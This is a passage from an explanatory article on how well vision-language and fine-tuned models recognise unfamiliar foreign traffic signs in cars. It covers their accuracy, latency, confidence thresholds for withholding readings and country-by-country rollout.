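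Gan and colleagues' test was easier in some ways. All their photographs were taken in sunny weather, and they used only samples of the three public collections. GPT-4o may also have seen the German benchmark during its training. In response to this concern, the team points out that their method also did well on the two Japanese collections, which are private. But without descriptions, GPT-4o did much worse on those two than on the public ones, which could be due to prior exposure to the public collections or to unfamiliar Japanese designs.

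Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of all three models in Zhao and colleagues' test to between 95% and 97%, but it also made them sensitive to wording. After training on class names, CLIP read 95.5% of signs correctly when given class names, but only 67.4% when the team added descriptions it had not trained with. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model will work with a new country's descriptions without further training.

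### Newer models and the time they need

Newer models still do badly when the list of possible signs is long. *SignRAG* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a GPT-5 model on clean drawings of 303 Ohio road signs, and they identified fewer than 10% when asked directly. Such models can usually read the words on an American sign, so they probably had trouble choosing the exact official type among many similar ones. *SignRAG* instead has a model describe the sign, searches a database for the closest descriptions, and lets a language model choose from that short list.

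*SignReasoner* (2026) tested newer models on complex signs, such as those for directions and lanes. The best model without special training, InternVL3-78B, scored 68.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, less than a tenth of its size, improved from 48.3% to 73.2% after training on such signs, so the training helped more than using a much larger model. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

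Gan and colleagues' method may also be too slow for some signs, since it takes 1.2 seconds per sign with GPT-4o. If a car at 80 km/h can read a stop sign from 50 metres away, it travels 27 metres before it gets the answer. That leaves 23 metres to stop, but the car needs about 35 even when braking hard. The delay matters less for speed limits, because the EU's rules allow two seconds after the car has passed the sign.

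GPT-4o also runs on OpenAI's computers, so the car would need a mobile connection at every sign. A manufacturer could in principle run an open model such as VITA-1.5 in the car, but it took 1.9 seconds per sign on the researchers' equipment and read only 61% of the Yokohama signs correctly, even with descriptions.

A slow model is more useful before the car goes on sale. At 1.2 seconds per sign, it could label 10,000 photographed signs in a little over three hours, and the manufacturer could then train a small, fast network on those labels. If the model is right 85% of the time, as in Yokohama, 1,500 of the labels will be wrong, about the same share as in the Austrian self-training experiment. People would therefore still have to check the labels, starting with the designs that are new to the manufacturer.

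### Showing nothing

Software can also detect that a sign is unfamiliar and withhold the reading, but a closed-set classifier needs a separate check to do this. For example, the software can measure how far the sign's features are from those of the training images and reject the sign if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A car maker that buys its sign recognition from a supplier may be unable to do this. *Online Black-Box Confidence Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that suppliers usually keep the network secret and deliver only its final output. The car maker then has to estimate each reading's reliability without access to the network, or require the supplier to provide a measure of it.

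A stricter threshold prevents more wrong readings but also suppresses more correct ones. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs abroad, of which 900 belong to known classes and 100 don't. Without a threshold, the classifier reads 860 of the known signs correctly and mislabels the other 140 signs. The last two columns show the total harm, with one point for each sign with no reading and two or ten points for each wrong reading. The figures are illustrative.

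| Threshold | Correct readings | Wrong readings | No reading | Harm if a wrong reading counts 2 | Harm if a wrong reading counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 140 | 0 | 280 | 1,400 |
| Lenient | 830 | 70 | 100 | 240 | 800 |
| Strict | 700 | 28 | 272 | 328 | 552 |

The lenient threshold halves the wrong readings and loses only 30 correct ones. The strict threshold removes another 42 wrong readings, but also 130 more correct ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong reading is more than about four times as harmful as no reading. That may be true when the car changes its own speed, but it is less likely when the car only shows a symbol on the dashboard. The same car could therefore use the lenient threshold for its display and the strict one for its cruise control.

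If the software ignores an unfamiliar speed limit sign and continues to display the old limit, the driver still sees a wrong number. It should instead mark the old limit as uncertain, but only when the unfamiliar sign might have changed it, as a round sign with a red rim might. A kangaroo warning doesn't need this response because it doesn't change the limit.

No threshold catches a sign that looks familiar but has a different meaning, such as a British 50.

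### A list of countries

The simplest precaution is to offer the function only in countries for which the manufacturer has prepared it. *Traffic sign detection system*, a section of a Seat Leon manual, lists 28 European countries where the system worked when the manual went to print. The list includes Andorra and Vatican City but not the EU members Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Cyprus and Malta. The EU's approval rules no longer allow such gaps for speed limits in new systems.

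A printed list protects only drivers who read it. Someone driving from Poland into Lithuania is unlikely to check the manual at the border, and the manual doesn't explain what the display does in Lithuania. Since the car can detect its position, it could switch the function off automatically and display the reason.

Switching everything off can also be too cautious. The German classifier in the Daimler experiment read 88% of the Austrian signs correctly before any adaptation, so switching it off in Austria would have suppressed about seven correct readings for every wrong one. A manufacturer could instead choose which types of sign to show in each country. If 50 km/h signs look the same in a new country but no-overtaking signs don't, the car could show the speed limits and leave out the overtaking bans until somebody has tested them.
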